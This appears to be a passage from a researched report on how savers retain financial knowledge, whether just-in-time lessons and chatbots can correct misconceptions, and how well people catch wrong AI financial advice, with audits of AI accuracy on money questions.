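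Tatel repeated the 1998 analysis using only skills that involve movement, and found that accuracy fell by 0.13 SD in the first week, compared with about 1 SD in the original. The sets of studies differed, but this fits the idea that mental skills account for much of the early loss. Physical skills also fade, but more slowly at first. *Procedural skill retention and decay* (2025), a journal article based on the same research, reports that people lost half the accuracy they had gained in training after about 6.5 months without practice, and half the speed after about 13 months.

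### Pilots who noticed the fault but did not check it

Airline pilots are a useful comparison for people who rely on AI assistants, because pilots also keep working while a machine does much of the task. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) put 16 working Boeing 747 pilots, who averaged nearly 18,000 flight hours, in a simulator and took away different parts of the automation.

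The pilots' hand flying held up fairly well, even though only two of the 16 ever practised with both the autopilot and the display that shows how to move the controls turned off. When they flew the arrival with both off, they missed 7 of 48 assigned speeds, compared with 4 of 48 on autopilot, a difference that was not statistically significant.

The pilots did worse when they had to navigate without the flight computer, which all of them had learned to do in training but none still practised. Fifteen could tune a radio beacon and fly to it, so they had not forgotten how the equipment worked. But only one pilot completed the exercise without a significant error. Most of the serious mistakes came from losing track of where the plane was or what had to happen next. Seven pilots, for example, were at least two nautical miles off in judging where they had to land or abandon the approach.

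Casner and colleagues also secretly disabled the warning system and gave the pilots a faulty altimeter, while another in the cockpit still worked. All 16 pilots remarked that something was wrong, but the researchers saw only 11 consult the other altimeter. The remaining five all strayed more than 300 feet from their assigned altitude, as did seven of the 11. Similarly, 15 pilots noticed a fault in the heading indicator, but only ten compared instruments and nine worked out what was wrong.

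Even an expert who notices an error may not check it. The study can't show how much ability the pilots had lost, because they hadn't taken the same tests earlier in their careers. Pilots whose minds wandered more during the session made more navigation errors. Casner and colleagues suggest that following along with the automation may maintain these skills, but distracted pilots may also simply fly worse. Casner and colleagues cite an earlier study that tested the same pilots before and after four months without flying. Their hand-eye skills remained good, but their memory for procedures and their ability to recognise abnormal situations deteriorated significantly.

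### What the saver is likely to keep

No study has followed savers for decades to see which parts of their knowledge last, so this paragraph infers from research on memory for Spanish and short stories and on pilots' skills. The saver seems most likely to remember at forty what a fee is, provided they learned it well at seventeen. The idea is simple, and pension statements and bank charges may refresh it. The saver must also have learned that two funds tracking the same index hold the same shares, which everyday life is much less likely to teach them.

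The ability to calculate what the fee costs over 30 years will probably fade first, because the calculation takes several steps and hardly anyone practises it. Without it, the saver may underestimate the cost and accept an assistant's claim that better management justifies the fee. But if they remember that the funds hold the same shares, they will know there is no better management to pay for, and will have enough reason to choose the cheaper fund even if they underestimate the cost.

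People's confidence in their knowledge of funds is the hardest to predict. In Rhode Island the extra confidence disappeared within a year, so a course at seventeen probably does little for a person's confidence at forty. But a six-minute video or a few web searches can easily raise it again, and a clear explanation from the assistant might do the same just when the saver ought to be checking its advice.

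What the saver needs to remember also depends on what the assistant shows. If both fees are on the screen, the saver only has to recognise that 1.1% is high. If the assistant names a fund but leaves out the fee, they have to remember to ask about it, which is harder because people can generally recognise more than they can recall unprompted.

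## Teaching people just before they decide

If people forget much of a course before they need it, one solution is to teach them closer to the decision. Fernandes and colleagues made the best-known case for this just-in-time education, and three large trials tested something close to it. The trials suggest that short, simple lessons can change what people do with their money, but none shows how much of the benefit comes from the timing.

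### The argument for teaching late

Fernandes and colleagues started from their finding that courses had smaller effects the longer researchers waited to measure them, but forgetting was only part of their argument. People probably pay more attention to a lesson they are about to use, and a seventeen-year-old with no money to invest has little reason to concentrate on index funds. Even people who remember a principle may fail to apply it years later to a decision that looks different from the example in class. Someone who learned about fees from a lesson on bank accounts might not think of them when choosing a fund.

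Fernandes and colleagues also suggested that a lesson may work better if it deals with a single behaviour. Most of a course on budgeting, debt, insurance and investing is irrelevant to the decision a person faces this week, and people may be less likely to follow through when they try to change several things at once. The researchers offered this as a question for research and had not tested it.

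They expected just-in-time education to work best for rare, predictable decisions, such as joining a pension plan or taking out a mortgage, and only where people's needs differ. If nearly everyone needs the same thing, an employer can make it the default and skip the lesson. Information does little to change habits or compulsive spending. It also does little against fraud, because nobody can predict when a fraudster will call. An AI assistant's errors are just as hard to plan for. A pension provider knows when an employee will choose a fund, but not when a chatbot will give that employee a bad answer.

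All this was based on comparing different courses that researchers had followed up after different delays. A direct test would give the same lesson to some people just before a decision and to others long before it.

### Loan costs on the cash envelope

A payday loan is a small, expensive loan that is due on the borrower's next payday. US lenders typically charged $15 to $17 for every $100 borrowed. A $17 fee every two weeks comes to about 442% a year (17% × 26). Borrowers who can't repay in full often renew the loan and pay the fee again.

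Bertrand and Morse (2010), in *Information Disclosure, Cognitive Biases and Payday Borrowing*, tested whether clearer information about these costs would reduce borrowing. They worked with 77 shops of a large US lender in 2008. Staff normally handed over the cash in a plain company envelope, but on randomly chosen days they used one of three others:

- **Dollar costs:** owing $300 costs $45 in fees after two weeks and $270 after three months, compared with $2.50 and $15 on a credit card.
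- **Interest rates:** a payday loan costs 443% a year, compared with 16% for a credit card, 18% for a car loan and 10% for a subprime mortgage.
- **Renewals:** a chart of how many times people typically renew a loan before they pay it off.

About a fifth of the borrowers, 1,441 people, let the researchers see their records. Over roughly the next four months, the control group borrowed in 54.2% of pay periods. The envelope with dollar costs lowered that by 5.9 percentage points, or 11%, and cut the average amount borrowed per pay period by $55, from $235. This envelope, which takes less than a minute to read, reduced how often people borrowed by roughly 0.12 standard deviations, slightly more than the average effect of financial education in the 76 trials that Kaiser and colleagues analysed.

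The other two envelopes had smaller effects on how often people borrowed, and most of the estimates were not statistically significant. The trial was too small to show that the dollar envelope worked better than the other two. Some customers also received a card for planning which daily expenses to cut, and it made no difference. The card came with the cash, as the envelopes did, so good timing was evidently not enough.

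A phone survey of 185 of the borrowers suggests why the dollar costs may have helped. When asked what it costs to borrow $300 for three months, about 40% did not know, and most of the others gave the fee for a single pay period without adding it up over the three months. A saver who thinks of a 1.1% fund fee as about $100 makes a similar mistake.

Customers got the envelope after they had agreed to that day's loan, so it could affect only later loans. They had taken an average of nine loans in the past year, so the next decision was rarely far off. The effect grew from 3.5 points in the first pay period to 6.4 in the second, perhaps because people needed time to find the money to repay what they owed. It showed no clear sign of fading before the records ended.

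Bertrand and Morse had loan data from only one lender, though they found a similar effect in the few areas where that lender had little or no local competition. Credit Slips' *Disclosure 2.5* (2013) raises a harder problem. The lender did not react to the envelopes, but if a law required them permanently, lenders might change their prices or sales methods to win the business back.

### Two drawers in Santo Domingo

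Drexler, Fischer and Schoar (2014), in *Keeping It Simple*, compared courses with different content but roughly the same timing. They randomly assigned 1,193 clients of a bank in the Dominican Republic, most of them women with very small businesses, to an accounting course, a course in rules of thumb or no course. Both courses met for three hours a week, accounting for six weeks and rules of thumb for five.

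The accounting course taught people to calculate their profits from records of sales and expenses. The rule-of-thumb course taught people to keep business and household money in two separate drawers and to leave an IOU whenever they moved cash from one to the other. At the end of the month, they could count the money in the business drawer to see how they had done.

The researchers surveyed the owners at least a year after the courses ended. The table gives each course's effect in percentage points.

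| | Control group | Accounting | Rules of thumb |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps business and personal cash separate | 71% | 0 | +8 |
| Keeps accounting records | 58% | +4 | +11 |
| Keeps separate business and personal accounts | 50% | +3 | +12 |
| Contradicts themselves when reporting sales or profits | 50% | −4 | −9 |

All four effects of the rule-of-thumb course were statistically significant, and none of the accounting course's effects were. The last row is the most convincing evidence, because people may claim good habits to please an interviewer but can't easily fake consistent figures. An owner counted as contradicting herself if, for example, she reported higher sales in a bad week than in a good one.

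When the two courses were compared directly, the difference on a combined index of business practices was not statistically significant for the whole sample. It was significant among the quarter of owners who started with the worst practices, and they gained four times as much from the rules-of-thumb course as from the accounting course.

Drexler and colleagues also had trainers visit half of the people in each course to go over the material again. The visits did not significantly improve results, so the extra time the simpler course left for repetition probably does not fully explain its success.

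### A rule for credit cards

In *Do not swipe the small stuff*, Theodos, Stacy and colleagues (2020) tested even shorter lessons, two rules of thumb, on almost 14,000 members of an Arizona credit union who carried credit card debt from month to month. One was "Don't swipe the small stuff. Use cash when it's under $20." The other was "Credit keeps charging. It adds approximately 20% to the total." The researchers explain in *An Evaluation of the Impacts of Two “Rules of Thumb”* (2016) that members received a rule by email twice a month for six months, in banners on the online banking page, on a magnetic calendar, or in some combination of these.

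The cash rule lowered people's card debt by $104 on average, or about 2%, according to CBS News' *Count 'em*. Commonwealth's *Rules of Thumb Show Success as Cost-Effective Tool* reports that the rule about the 20% charge lowered it by $58, but that result was not statistically significant. That rule seemed to help people under 40, who owed $160 less. The messages cost about 50 cents a person, so even a 2% reduction was cheap. These figures describe debt at six months, when the messages ended, so they may not show whether the effect lasted.

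The CFPB, the US consumer finance regulator, commissioned the trial. Its paper *The power of light-touch financial education* presents the rules as education, but the cash rule is closer to advice, since people can follow it without learning how card interest works. The rule that explained the cost had the smaller estimated effect, although the difference could be due to chance.

### Timing or simplicity?

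| Trial | When people got the lesson | What they got | Last measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payday loans | Once, with the cash from a loan | A few figures or a chart | About 4 months |
| Small businesses | Weekly classes, with no particular decision ahead | A set of simple routines | At least 12 months |
| Credit cards | Repeatedly for six months | One short rule | About 6 months |

The payday and credit card lessons were both well timed and very short, so either feature could explain their effects. The credit card messages were also repetitive, and they rarely reached anyone at the till. Only the Dominican trial compared a simple lesson with a fuller one, and it found that simplicity helped a year later, even without special timing. But a shopkeeper uses the two drawers every day, which keeps the rule fresh, while a saver may choose a fund only once in ten years.

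To separate the effect of simplicity from the effect of timing, researchers would need four groups of savers. Two groups would get a one-line rule about fund fees, one on the day they chose a fund and the other a year earlier. The other two would get a full lesson at those same times. If the rule worked equally well at both times, schools could teach it, and nobody would need to reach savers just before they chose. For now, the evidence for simplicity is somewhat better than the evidence for timing.

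### A chatbot as the teacher

Fernandes and colleagues considered how to reach people shortly before a decision an unsolved problem. They thought software that recommends financial products might provide some just-in-time lessons, and that people would need some of this teaching to have a useful conversation about what suits them. Chatbots partly solve the problem of reaching people, who now bring their decisions to chatbots.

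In *Breaking Bad Financial Habits*, Ross, So and Lo (2026) tested whether a chatbot can correct financial misconceptions. They ran three experiments with US adults in full-time work, using OpenAI's GPT-4o, a model from 2024, and registered their plans in advance. Participants rated ten common misconceptions from −100 (strongly disagree) to 100 (strongly agree) without knowing that the statements were wrong. Each person then explained why they agreed with the one they had rated highest, and rated it again at the end.

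Many of these beliefs would matter to the saver. For almost four in ten participants in the second experiment, the strongest misconception was about choosing funds. Some believed that actively managed funds tend to earn more, and others believed that all S&P 500 index funds are interchangeable, even though their fees differ.

In the first experiment, the researchers told the chatbot to persuade people that their belief was wrong. Agreement with the belief fell by about 30 points more than agreement with neutral statements, such as "Cats are better pets than dogs", that people also discussed with a chatbot. The change was still there ten days later among the 114 people who came back. On average, people ended up near zero on the agreement scale, so they had become unsure rather than adopting the opposite view. That doubt could be enough to make a saver check a fund's fees.

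The second experiment compared this correcting chatbot with a neutral one. Other participants wrote out their reasons for the belief without a chatbot, or did an unrelated task. The correcting chatbot lowered agreement by 49 points compared with the unrelated task. The neutral chatbot made no difference on average, but 27.6% of the people who used it increased their agreement with the misconception by at least five points, compared with 10.8% after the unrelated task. Writing out reasons also strengthened some people's beliefs, but less often.

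Ross and colleagues conclude that a chatbot must be directed to correct people, and that undirected conversation can do harm. Their experiment supports a narrower conclusion because, unlike an ordinary assistant, their neutral chatbot had been told not to change anyone's mind. Without that instruction, it might have corrected more people, but it might also have misled some, since GPT-4o agreed on average with several of the misconceptions when the researchers asked it directly. Newer models may well do better.

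The correcting chatbot also had advantages besides its aim. Its instructions included the right answer, with reasons from finance professors, and only its conversations ran to several turns. The researchers excluded people who sent it fewer than three relevant messages but didn't apply a similar filter to the other groups, so the 49 points probably overstate its effect. The experiment shows that a chatbot can deliver a correction once somebody else has identified the mistake. Savers can't ask for that correction because they don't know which of their beliefs is wrong.

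In the third experiment, the correcting chatbot pitched its replies at, above or below people's own rating of their financial knowledge. Replies at their self-rated level lowered agreement by 54 points, and replies well above it worked about as well. Replies well below it lowered agreement by only about 26 points, and people found them less convincing.

Some of that gap may reflect who was in each group. The researchers counted a reply as mismatched only if it was at least three levels from the person's own on a seven-level scale, so nobody near the bottom could receive replies below their level. The people who did receive them were therefore a more knowledgeable group, and in the first experiment people who rated their knowledge above average had changed their minds less. This also helps reconcile the result with the Dominican trial, where simple lessons were most clearly better for the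 owners with the worst practices.

*Learning From AI‐Generated Financial Educational Content* (2026), an experiment in the *Journal of Consumer Affairs*, tested lessons on budgeting, debt and investing that ChatGPT wrote. People rated their own knowledge higher afterwards, and those who already had more financial literacy gained more. The gains did not consistently improve their financial well-being, particularly when they were worried about debt.

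People rated their own knowledge, so they may have learned something or only felt more confident, as the students in Rhode Island did after their online modules. If the gains were real, lessons like these could widen the gap between people who know a lot about money and people who know little. Ross and colleagues found that people who rated their knowledge below average changed their minds more, but they measured one belief that the chatbot was meant to change. Readers of a general lesson have to work out which part applies to them.

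### Asking for the lesson and using it

Just-in-time education through a chatbot works only if a person first recognises that a decision calls for help. The payday borrowers did not have to, because they were given the envelope with their cash without asking for it. A chatbot usually responds only when asked, and a saver who thinks all S&P 500 funds are interchangeable has no reason to ask. Fernandes and colleagues point out that information mostly changes how people judge the options they are already considering. A saver might ask for help choosing between two funds on a bank's website without wondering whether another bank sells a cheaper one. A pension provider could prompt savers, since it knows when they are about to choose.

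People also have to work through the lesson instead of only taking the answer. Fernandes and colleagues describe people close to a decision as "impatient for closure", so this is the hardest time to get them to study. The payday envelope gave costs without a recommendation, so borrowers had to draw their own conclusion. A chatbot can give a recommendation and an explanation in the same reply, and a busy person can take the recommendation without reading the explanation.

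Even people paid to take part often did not engage for long. In Ross and colleagues' first experiment, 43% of the participants who passed the other checks did not exchange three relevant messages with the chatbot. They had no money at stake, but they also had no recommendation to act on. A saver who can already see a fund's name on the screen has even less reason to keep reading. If the assistant recommends the cheaper fund and the saver buys it without learning why, they have made a good choice but will be no better at spotting a bad recommendation next time.

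## What it takes to catch a wrong answer

A saver has to complete four steps to catch the assistant's mistake about the two index funds, and failing at any one leaves them in the expensive fund. They can also wrongly reject good advice. That risk grows as assistants improve, because there are fewer errors to catch and more correct answers to reject.

### Four steps

| Step | In the fund example | What the saver needs |
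|---|---|---|
| Suspect the answer | Wonder whether 1.1% is a lot | A rough idea of what funds charge, or of where assistants go wrong |
| Know what would settle it | Realise that the fee should decide the choice | The fact that funds tracking the same index hold the same shares |
| Look it up or work it out | Find each fund's index and fee in its own documents | The ability to find and read a fund document |
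| Act on the result | Buy the other fund | Enough confidence in the reason to go against the assistant |

*Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026), a review of studies in which people used AI to get something done, describes two ways people can come to suspect an answer. Something in it may look wrong, or they may know that answers of that type, such as those containing figures, are prone to error. A saver with no idea what funds charge can still suspect a fee the AI gives for the second reason.

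Knowing which fact would settle the question takes the most financial knowledge. A careful saver who doesn't know to check the fee may spend an hour comparing the funds' past returns and end up more confident in the wrong fund. Looking up the fee in a source other than the assistant is mostly a general skill.

People often stop partway, like the five airline pilots who remarked on the faulty altimeter but did not consult the working one.

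To catch a wrong answer, a saver must complete all four steps. If they have an 80% chance of completing each step they reach, they catch only 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 41% of wrong answers. Blanchard and colleagues found that nearly all the studies measured whether people relied on an answer, but few measured whether they doubted or checked it. A low catch rate therefore seldom shows which step failed.

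People can also skip the two middle steps and reject an answer just because it feels wrong. Whether this helps depends on how often the assistant makes mistakes.

### When rejecting answers helps

Suppose a person must choose between two options, one of them right, and an assistant recommends one. Let p be the share of recommendations that are wrong, h the catch rate (the share of wrong recommendations the person rejects) and f the false alarm rate (the share of correct recommendations they reject).

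Someone who always follows the assistant is right 1 − p of the time. Each time they reject a wrong answer they gain a correct decision, and each time they reject a correct answer they lose one. Their accuracy is therefore:

1 − p + p·h − (1 − p)·f

Rejecting answers raises accuracy only if p·h is greater than (1 − p)·f, or:

h/f > (1 − p)/p

A saver might reject 60% of an assistant's wrong answers and 20% of its correct ones. If 25 answers in 100 are wrong, they fix 15 and spoil 15, so they do no better than if they had followed every recommendation. With the same judgement and a better assistant, which gets only 20 answers in 1,000 wrong, they fix 12 and spoil 196, and so make almost a fifth fewer correct decisions than if they had followed every recommendation.

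| Share of answers that are wrong | h/f must exceed | Highest break-even false alarm rate for someone who catches half |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 3 | 16.7% |
| 10% | 9 | 5.6% |
| 5% | 19 | 2.6% |
| 2% | 49 | 1.0% |

The requirement is stricter with more than two options, because rejecting a wrong answer doesn't tell the person which of the others is right. If they then find the right one only half the time, each ratio in the table doubles.

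The formula also treats both mistakes as equally costly. That is true of the two funds, since the saver loses the same $13,800 by accepting a wrong recommendation or rejecting a correct one. Where the losses differ, the ratio to beat becomes:

(1 − p)/p × (loss from rejecting a correct answer ÷ loss from accepting a wrong one)

*Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026), a paper on how to test people's skill with AI, gives a general version of this rule. Suppose an assistant tells the saver that a message from their bank is genuine, and 2% of such verdicts are wrong. Trusting a fake message would cost $5,000, while doubting a genuine one would mean phoning the bank, which would take perhaps $50 worth of the saver's time. The ratio to beat falls from 49 to 0.49. Someone who rejects every verdict, wrong or correct, has a ratio of 1, which is above 0.49, so the saver should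 phone the bank every time.

### Telling right from wrong

A person can raise their catch rate just by rejecting more answers of every kind. To separate that from real skill, psychologists use signal detection theory. Imagine that every answer gives a person some feeling that it is wrong. Wrong answers produce a stronger feeling on average, but the two groups overlap, and the person rejects an answer when the feeling passes a certain cutoff. Sensitivity, written d′ ("d prime"), is the distance between the two averages, in standard deviations:

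d′ = z(h) − z(f)

Here z converts a share into a position on the bell curve, so that z(50%) is 0, z(84%) is about 1 and z(16%) is about −1. Someone who catches 84% of wrong answers and rejects 16% of correct ones has a d′ of about 2. Someone with a d′ of 0 rejects correct answers as often as wrong ones.

Another way to read d′ is to imagine showing someone a wrong answer next to a correct one and asking which is wrong. They would pick correctly half the time with a d′ of 0, about 76% of the time with a d′ of 1, and about 92% of the time with a d′ of 2.

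Moving the cutoff changes how much a person rejects but not their d′. A warning that makes people more suspicious may therefore raise the catch rate without making them any better at spotting errors. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* points out that a test that scores only caught errors rewards suspicion, and recommends mixing true but surprising statements in with the errors.

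### Are these used cars overpriced?

A recent experiment shows how low sensitivity can be when people judge by feel. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) recruited 240 adults in Germany and Austria who had bought or evaluated used cars but did not work in the trade. Each person decided whether the asking price was reasonable or too high for 16 real listings with photographs and specifications. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 recommended one of the two answers for each listing. Three car experts had independently decided which answer was right.

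There were only two possible answers, so anyone who rejected a wrong recommendation was right, and the break-even formula applies. The researchers chose the listings so that the model was wrong on exactly 25% of them, and they didn't plant any of the errors.

Some people saw only the recommendation. Others also saw a written explanation, the model's separate conclusions from the photographs alone and the specifications alone, or both. The d′ values below come from the average rates in each group.

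| What people saw | Wrong advice rejected | Correct advice rejected | d′ | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation only | 43.8% | 32.2% | 0.31 | 61.8% |
| With separate assessments | 36% | 28% | 0.24 | 63.1% |
| With an explanation | 40% | 28% | 0.33 | 63.9% |
| With both | 35.4% | 22.6% | 0.38 | 66.9% |

Because 25% of the advice was wrong, accepting every recommendation would have made people right 75% of the time. To do better than that, they had to reject wrong advice at more than three times the rate at which they rejected correct advice. The best group rejected wrong advice at 1.6 times the rate, so everyone would have done better by accepting all the advice.

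The group that saw the most information was about five points more accurate than the group that saw only the recommendation, but it caught fewer errors. It was more accurate because it rejected correct advice much less often, so the gain isn't evidence that the extra information helped people check the advice. Mishra and colleagues found no sign that the explanations or separate assessments helped people tell good advice from bad, and the small differences in d′ don't suggest otherwise.

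People with a d′ of 0.31 can't fix this by being more suspicious. To catch 80% of the wrong recommendations, they would have to reject about 70% of the correct ones, and their accuracy would fall to about 42%.

Agreement between the two assessments was especially misleading. The researchers set the model to be right 75% of the time whether or not the assessments agreed, so agreement didn't make a recommendation more likely to be right. But when people could see that the assessments agreed, they rejected only 25% of wrong recommendations, compared with 37.5% when the assessments were hidden. Both assessments came from the same model and could share its errors. A saver who asks one chatbot the same question in two ways may likewise be wrongly reassured by matching answers.

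The experiment may understate what people can do. Participants earned a fixed fee however well they judged. The catch rates are based on only 16 wrongly judged listings, and group averages can hide some of the sensitivity of individual members. The interface showed no prices of similar cars, and the explanations described the model's reasoning without adding evidence about the car, so people had little to go on besides their impression of the listing.

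People's sensitivity is also low on tasks that have nothing to do with cars. In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) reanalysed more than 41,000 decisions from ten datasets, on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer and spotting false headlines. When the AI disagreed with people, they switched to its answer 34% of the time if it was right and 20% of the time if it was wrong, which gives a sensitivity (d′) of about 0.4.

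In *EduPanel* (2026), experts on teaching did much better when they checked an AI system's ratings of teaching videos. They caught 44% of the planted errors, almost the same share as the car buyers who saw only the recommendation, but disputed just 10% of the correct ratings, which gives a d′ of about 1.1. Judged by catch rates alone, the two groups would seem equally good at checking. The experts caught 55% of the largest errors and 29% of the smallest.

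### What changes as assistants improve

Suppose the car buyers who saw the most information still rejected 35.4% of wrong advice and 22.6% of correct advice, but the model was wrong only 2% of the time. In 1,000 decisions, they would fix 7 of the model's 20 errors and reject about 220 of its 980 correct answers. They would be right about 77% of the time, compared with 98% for the model alone.

People would probably become less suspicious of a better model, but research on automated diagnosis, summarised in *Transparent systems, opaque results*, suggests they wouldn't adjust enough. As automation becomes more reliable, people depend on it more, but not as much as its reliability warrants, so they fall further short of the best they could do.

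Rejecting only the answers that feel most wrong doesn't solve the problem either. Under the bell-curve model, someone with the car buyers' sensitivity could reach a ratio of 3 by being extremely selective, but they would catch fewer than one wrong answer in a hundred. To break even while catching half the errors, a person needs a d′ of about 1.0 when 25% of answers are wrong and about 2.3 when 2% are.

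A much better option is to treat suspicion as a reason to look something up. Suppose people suspect 43.8% of wrong answers and 32.2% of correct ones, as in the group that saw only the recommendation, but look up a decisive fact before rejecting any. If they then reject 90% of the wrong answers they check and 1% of the correct ones, their catch rate is 0.438 × 0.9 ≈ 39% and their false alarm rate is 0.322 × 0.01 ≈ 0.3%. The ratio of catch rate to false alarm rate is over 120, well above the 49 they need when 2% of answers are wrong. The same poor hunches now do more good than harm, because a mistaken suspicion usually wastes only the time it takes to look something up.

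In 1,000 decisions, these people would spend that time looking up about 324 answers, and would correct 8 wrong answers and change 3 right ones to wrong. They would still miss most of the errors, because more than half the wrong answers never made them suspicious. For a decision as large as choosing a pension fund, it makes more sense to look up the fee whether or not the answer seems odd.

An experiment on checking sources gives some idea of how well people do this in practice. Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) had 162 people judge AI-generated answers about three articles on wildlife conservation, with about 30% of the answers deliberately wrong. People could consult the full article, the three passages that best matched the answer, or another AI's explanation of whether the answer was right. The researchers left out most cases in which people had not opened this material. Their figures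 on accuracy and acceptance imply the following rates:

| What people could consult | Catch rate | False alarm rate | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | 74% | 9% | 2.0 |
| Three passages | 81% | 16% | 1.9 |
| AI explanation | 41% | 2% | 1.8 |

All three groups were far more sensitive than the car buyers and did better than they would have by accepting every answer. The tasks were too different for an exact comparison, but having a text that settles the question clearly helps.

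Even so, none of these groups reached a ratio of 49. People with the full article were about eight times as likely to reject a wrong answer as a correct one. At that ratio, rejecting answers would do more harm than good if only 2% of them were wrong. Many of the answers were lists or summaries, which people judged less accurately than short answers such as where a study took place. Comparing two fees should produce fewer false alarms than comparing a summary with an article, although no experiment here measured that. The saver could still reject a good recommendation by misreading a fee or failing to notice that the funds track different indexes.

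People with the AI explanation accepted more than half of the wrong answers, which is worrying. But if only 10% of answers were wrong and each group's rates stayed the same, they would be right about 92% of the time, compared with 89% for people with the full article, because a low false alarm rate matters more when errors are rare. So the way of checking that works best in an experiment full of errors may not work best with an assistant that is rarely wrong.

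### Rare errors are easier to miss

These calculations have assumed that people's catch rate stays the same as errors become rarer, but research on visual search suggests that it falls. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* recounts a 2005 study in which Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues had people look for a target among other objects. People missed the target 7% of the time when it was present in 50% of the images, and 30% of the time when it was present in 1%. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* describes similar findings for radiologists, airport baggage screeners and drivers, and notes that the effect is hard to reduce.

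The effect can be large even when targets are not very rare. In *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026) analysed an experiment in which students sorted images of blood cells. When 10% of the cells were cancerous, the students missed 51% of the cancerous ones. A majority vote among seven students missed slightly more, because a vote helps only if each person is right more often than not.

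People do not seem to lose their ability to recognise rare targets. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications and found no significant change in d′, a measure of that ability. People had shifted their cutoff, becoming much more reluctant to report a target. The size of that shift is uncertain because smaller studies found larger shifts, which can happen when journals favour striking results. Lapses of attention may also contribute, as Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, link missed targets to attention drifting during the search.

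Some of this reluctance is sensible. The break-even formula also implies that people should reject fewer answers as errors become rarer, if a miss and a false alarm are equally harmful. The reluctance becomes dangerous when a miss does far more harm than a false alarm, as with a tumour or a fake message from a bank.

The effect may be weaker for people who use AI assistants. Caruso and colleagues found a larger effect when people learned after every image whether they had been right, since this reminded them how rare the targets were. A saver seldom learns whether an assistant's answer was right. In some sorting tasks without such feedback, people did the reverse and counted more borderline cases as targets when real ones became rare. A saver who did that would grow more suspicious of good answers as the assistant improved.

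No experiment seems to have varied only how often an AI is wrong. The closest is *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues, 2026), in which 48 doctors and final-year medical students classified recordings of heart sounds as normal or abnormal with advice from an AI. Over four rounds of ten recordings, the share of correct advice fell from 90% to 60%, then 50%, then zero.

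In the first round, the AI made only one error, and people would have done better to follow it every time. They were right 81% of the time, so even if they missed that error, they must have rejected almost 10% of the AI's correct advice. In the last round, when all the advice was wrong, they rejected only 58% of it and did worse than people had done before seeing any advice.

Afterwards, only six of the 48 mentioned that the AI had become less reliable. When the researchers asked directly, 18 said they had noticed. The study can't isolate the effect of rare errors. Everyone went through the rounds in the same order, so people may have learned to trust the AI in the early ones, and in the last round the researchers also paired each sound with a picture of a different recording.

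If trained people can't tell after dozens of cases whether an AI is wrong 10% or 50% of the time, a saver who asks about funds a few times in their life has little chance of estimating p. Without that estimate, they can't know how selective to be when they judge answers by feel. They hardly need to know p if they check a fact that almost never leads them to reject a correct answer. With a false alarm rate of zero, any errors they catch are a gain, however accurate the assistant is.

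## How often people follow wrong AI advice

In audits from 2026, the share of AI answers about money that were wrong ranged from almost none to more than half, depending on the question and on what the auditors counted as wrong. Experiments more consistently find that most people follow a wrong AI answer unless they already felt sure of their own.

### How often assistants are wrong about money

The largest audit comes from Saturn, a UK company that supplies AI to financial advice firms. Randall (2026) reports in *AI chatbots give wrong financial answers most of the time, study finds* that Saturn asked 17 current models 121 questions on subjects such as mortgages, pensions and inheritance tax, five times each. On average, 43% of the answers passed. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, with reasoning switched on, had the highest pass rate at 61%, and the best free model, ChatGPT-5.6 Luna, had a pass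 rate of 44%. On hard questions, which combined several tax rules with exact figures, the average pass rate was 12%.

But Saturn's standard was strict. An answer passed only if it included every figure, rule, warning and deadline that Saturn required, and more than half of the failures (55.5%) were answers that left something out. Invented rules and out-of-date guidance made up 8.4% of failures, or about 5% of all answers. If every failure that Saturn did not class as an omission contained a false statement, about 25% of all answers would be false. The true share is therefore probably between 5% and 25%. Saturn also sells to firms that compete with free chatbots, which gives it a reason to mark them harshly.

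An assistant can cost a saver money by leaving something out, even if everything it says is true. If it describes the 1.1% fund accurately but doesn't mention the fee, the saver still loses $13,800.

Current models do much better on some subjects than on others. *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* (2026) gives separate scores for each area of personal finance:

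| | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retirement and pensions | 100% | 100% | 95% |
| Personal income tax | 100% | 75% | 70% |
| Debt and mortgages | 68% | 53% | 84% |

Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 also scored almost perfectly on portfolio diversification, the subject closest to the saver's question. The smaller, older GPT-4.1-mini scored 84% on debt and mortgages, well ahead of GPT-5.4. Scores differ in steps of about five points, so each subject probably had only around 20 questions, and some of the differences between models may be due to chance.

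Most people don't use the best model on its best setting. In Saturn's audit, free models failed 63% of the time and paid ones 49%. Choukhmane and colleagues ran GPT-5.2 with little reasoning because ChatGPT answers most consumer questions with fast models that use little computing power.

A model can also give different answers to the same question, so Saturn asked every model each question five times. In *Should a chatbot manage your bank account?*, Peat (2026) reports on a University of Georgia study that found that chatbots give inconsistent financial advice. A saver who gets two different recommendations at least has a reason to check them.

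Some advice can't be checked against a known correct answer. In *Same Person, Different Advice* (2026), researchers gave seven models the profiles of 800 real households and changed only the household's stated willingness to take risks. The models adjusted their advice on how much to hold in shares about as strongly as when the researchers told them the household's answer about risk was very reliable, although the two Claude models reacted somewhat less. But 41% of households in a US panel gave a different answer two years later. Warning the models about this created another problem, because they then advised clients unwilling to take any risk to hold 22% in shares instead of 4%.

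Cautious AI advice can also cost investors money. King's Business School's *AI investment advice may sacrifice returns without reducing risk* compares the advice that nine models and 190 professional advisers gave the same ten fictional wealthy clients. Most of the models recommended more cautious portfolios, which could cost an investor up to £42,000 for every £100,000 over 20 years and did little to reduce long-term swings in value. The advisers' fees used up much of their advantage. Savers can't look up how much of their money belongs in shares the way they can look up a fund's fee.

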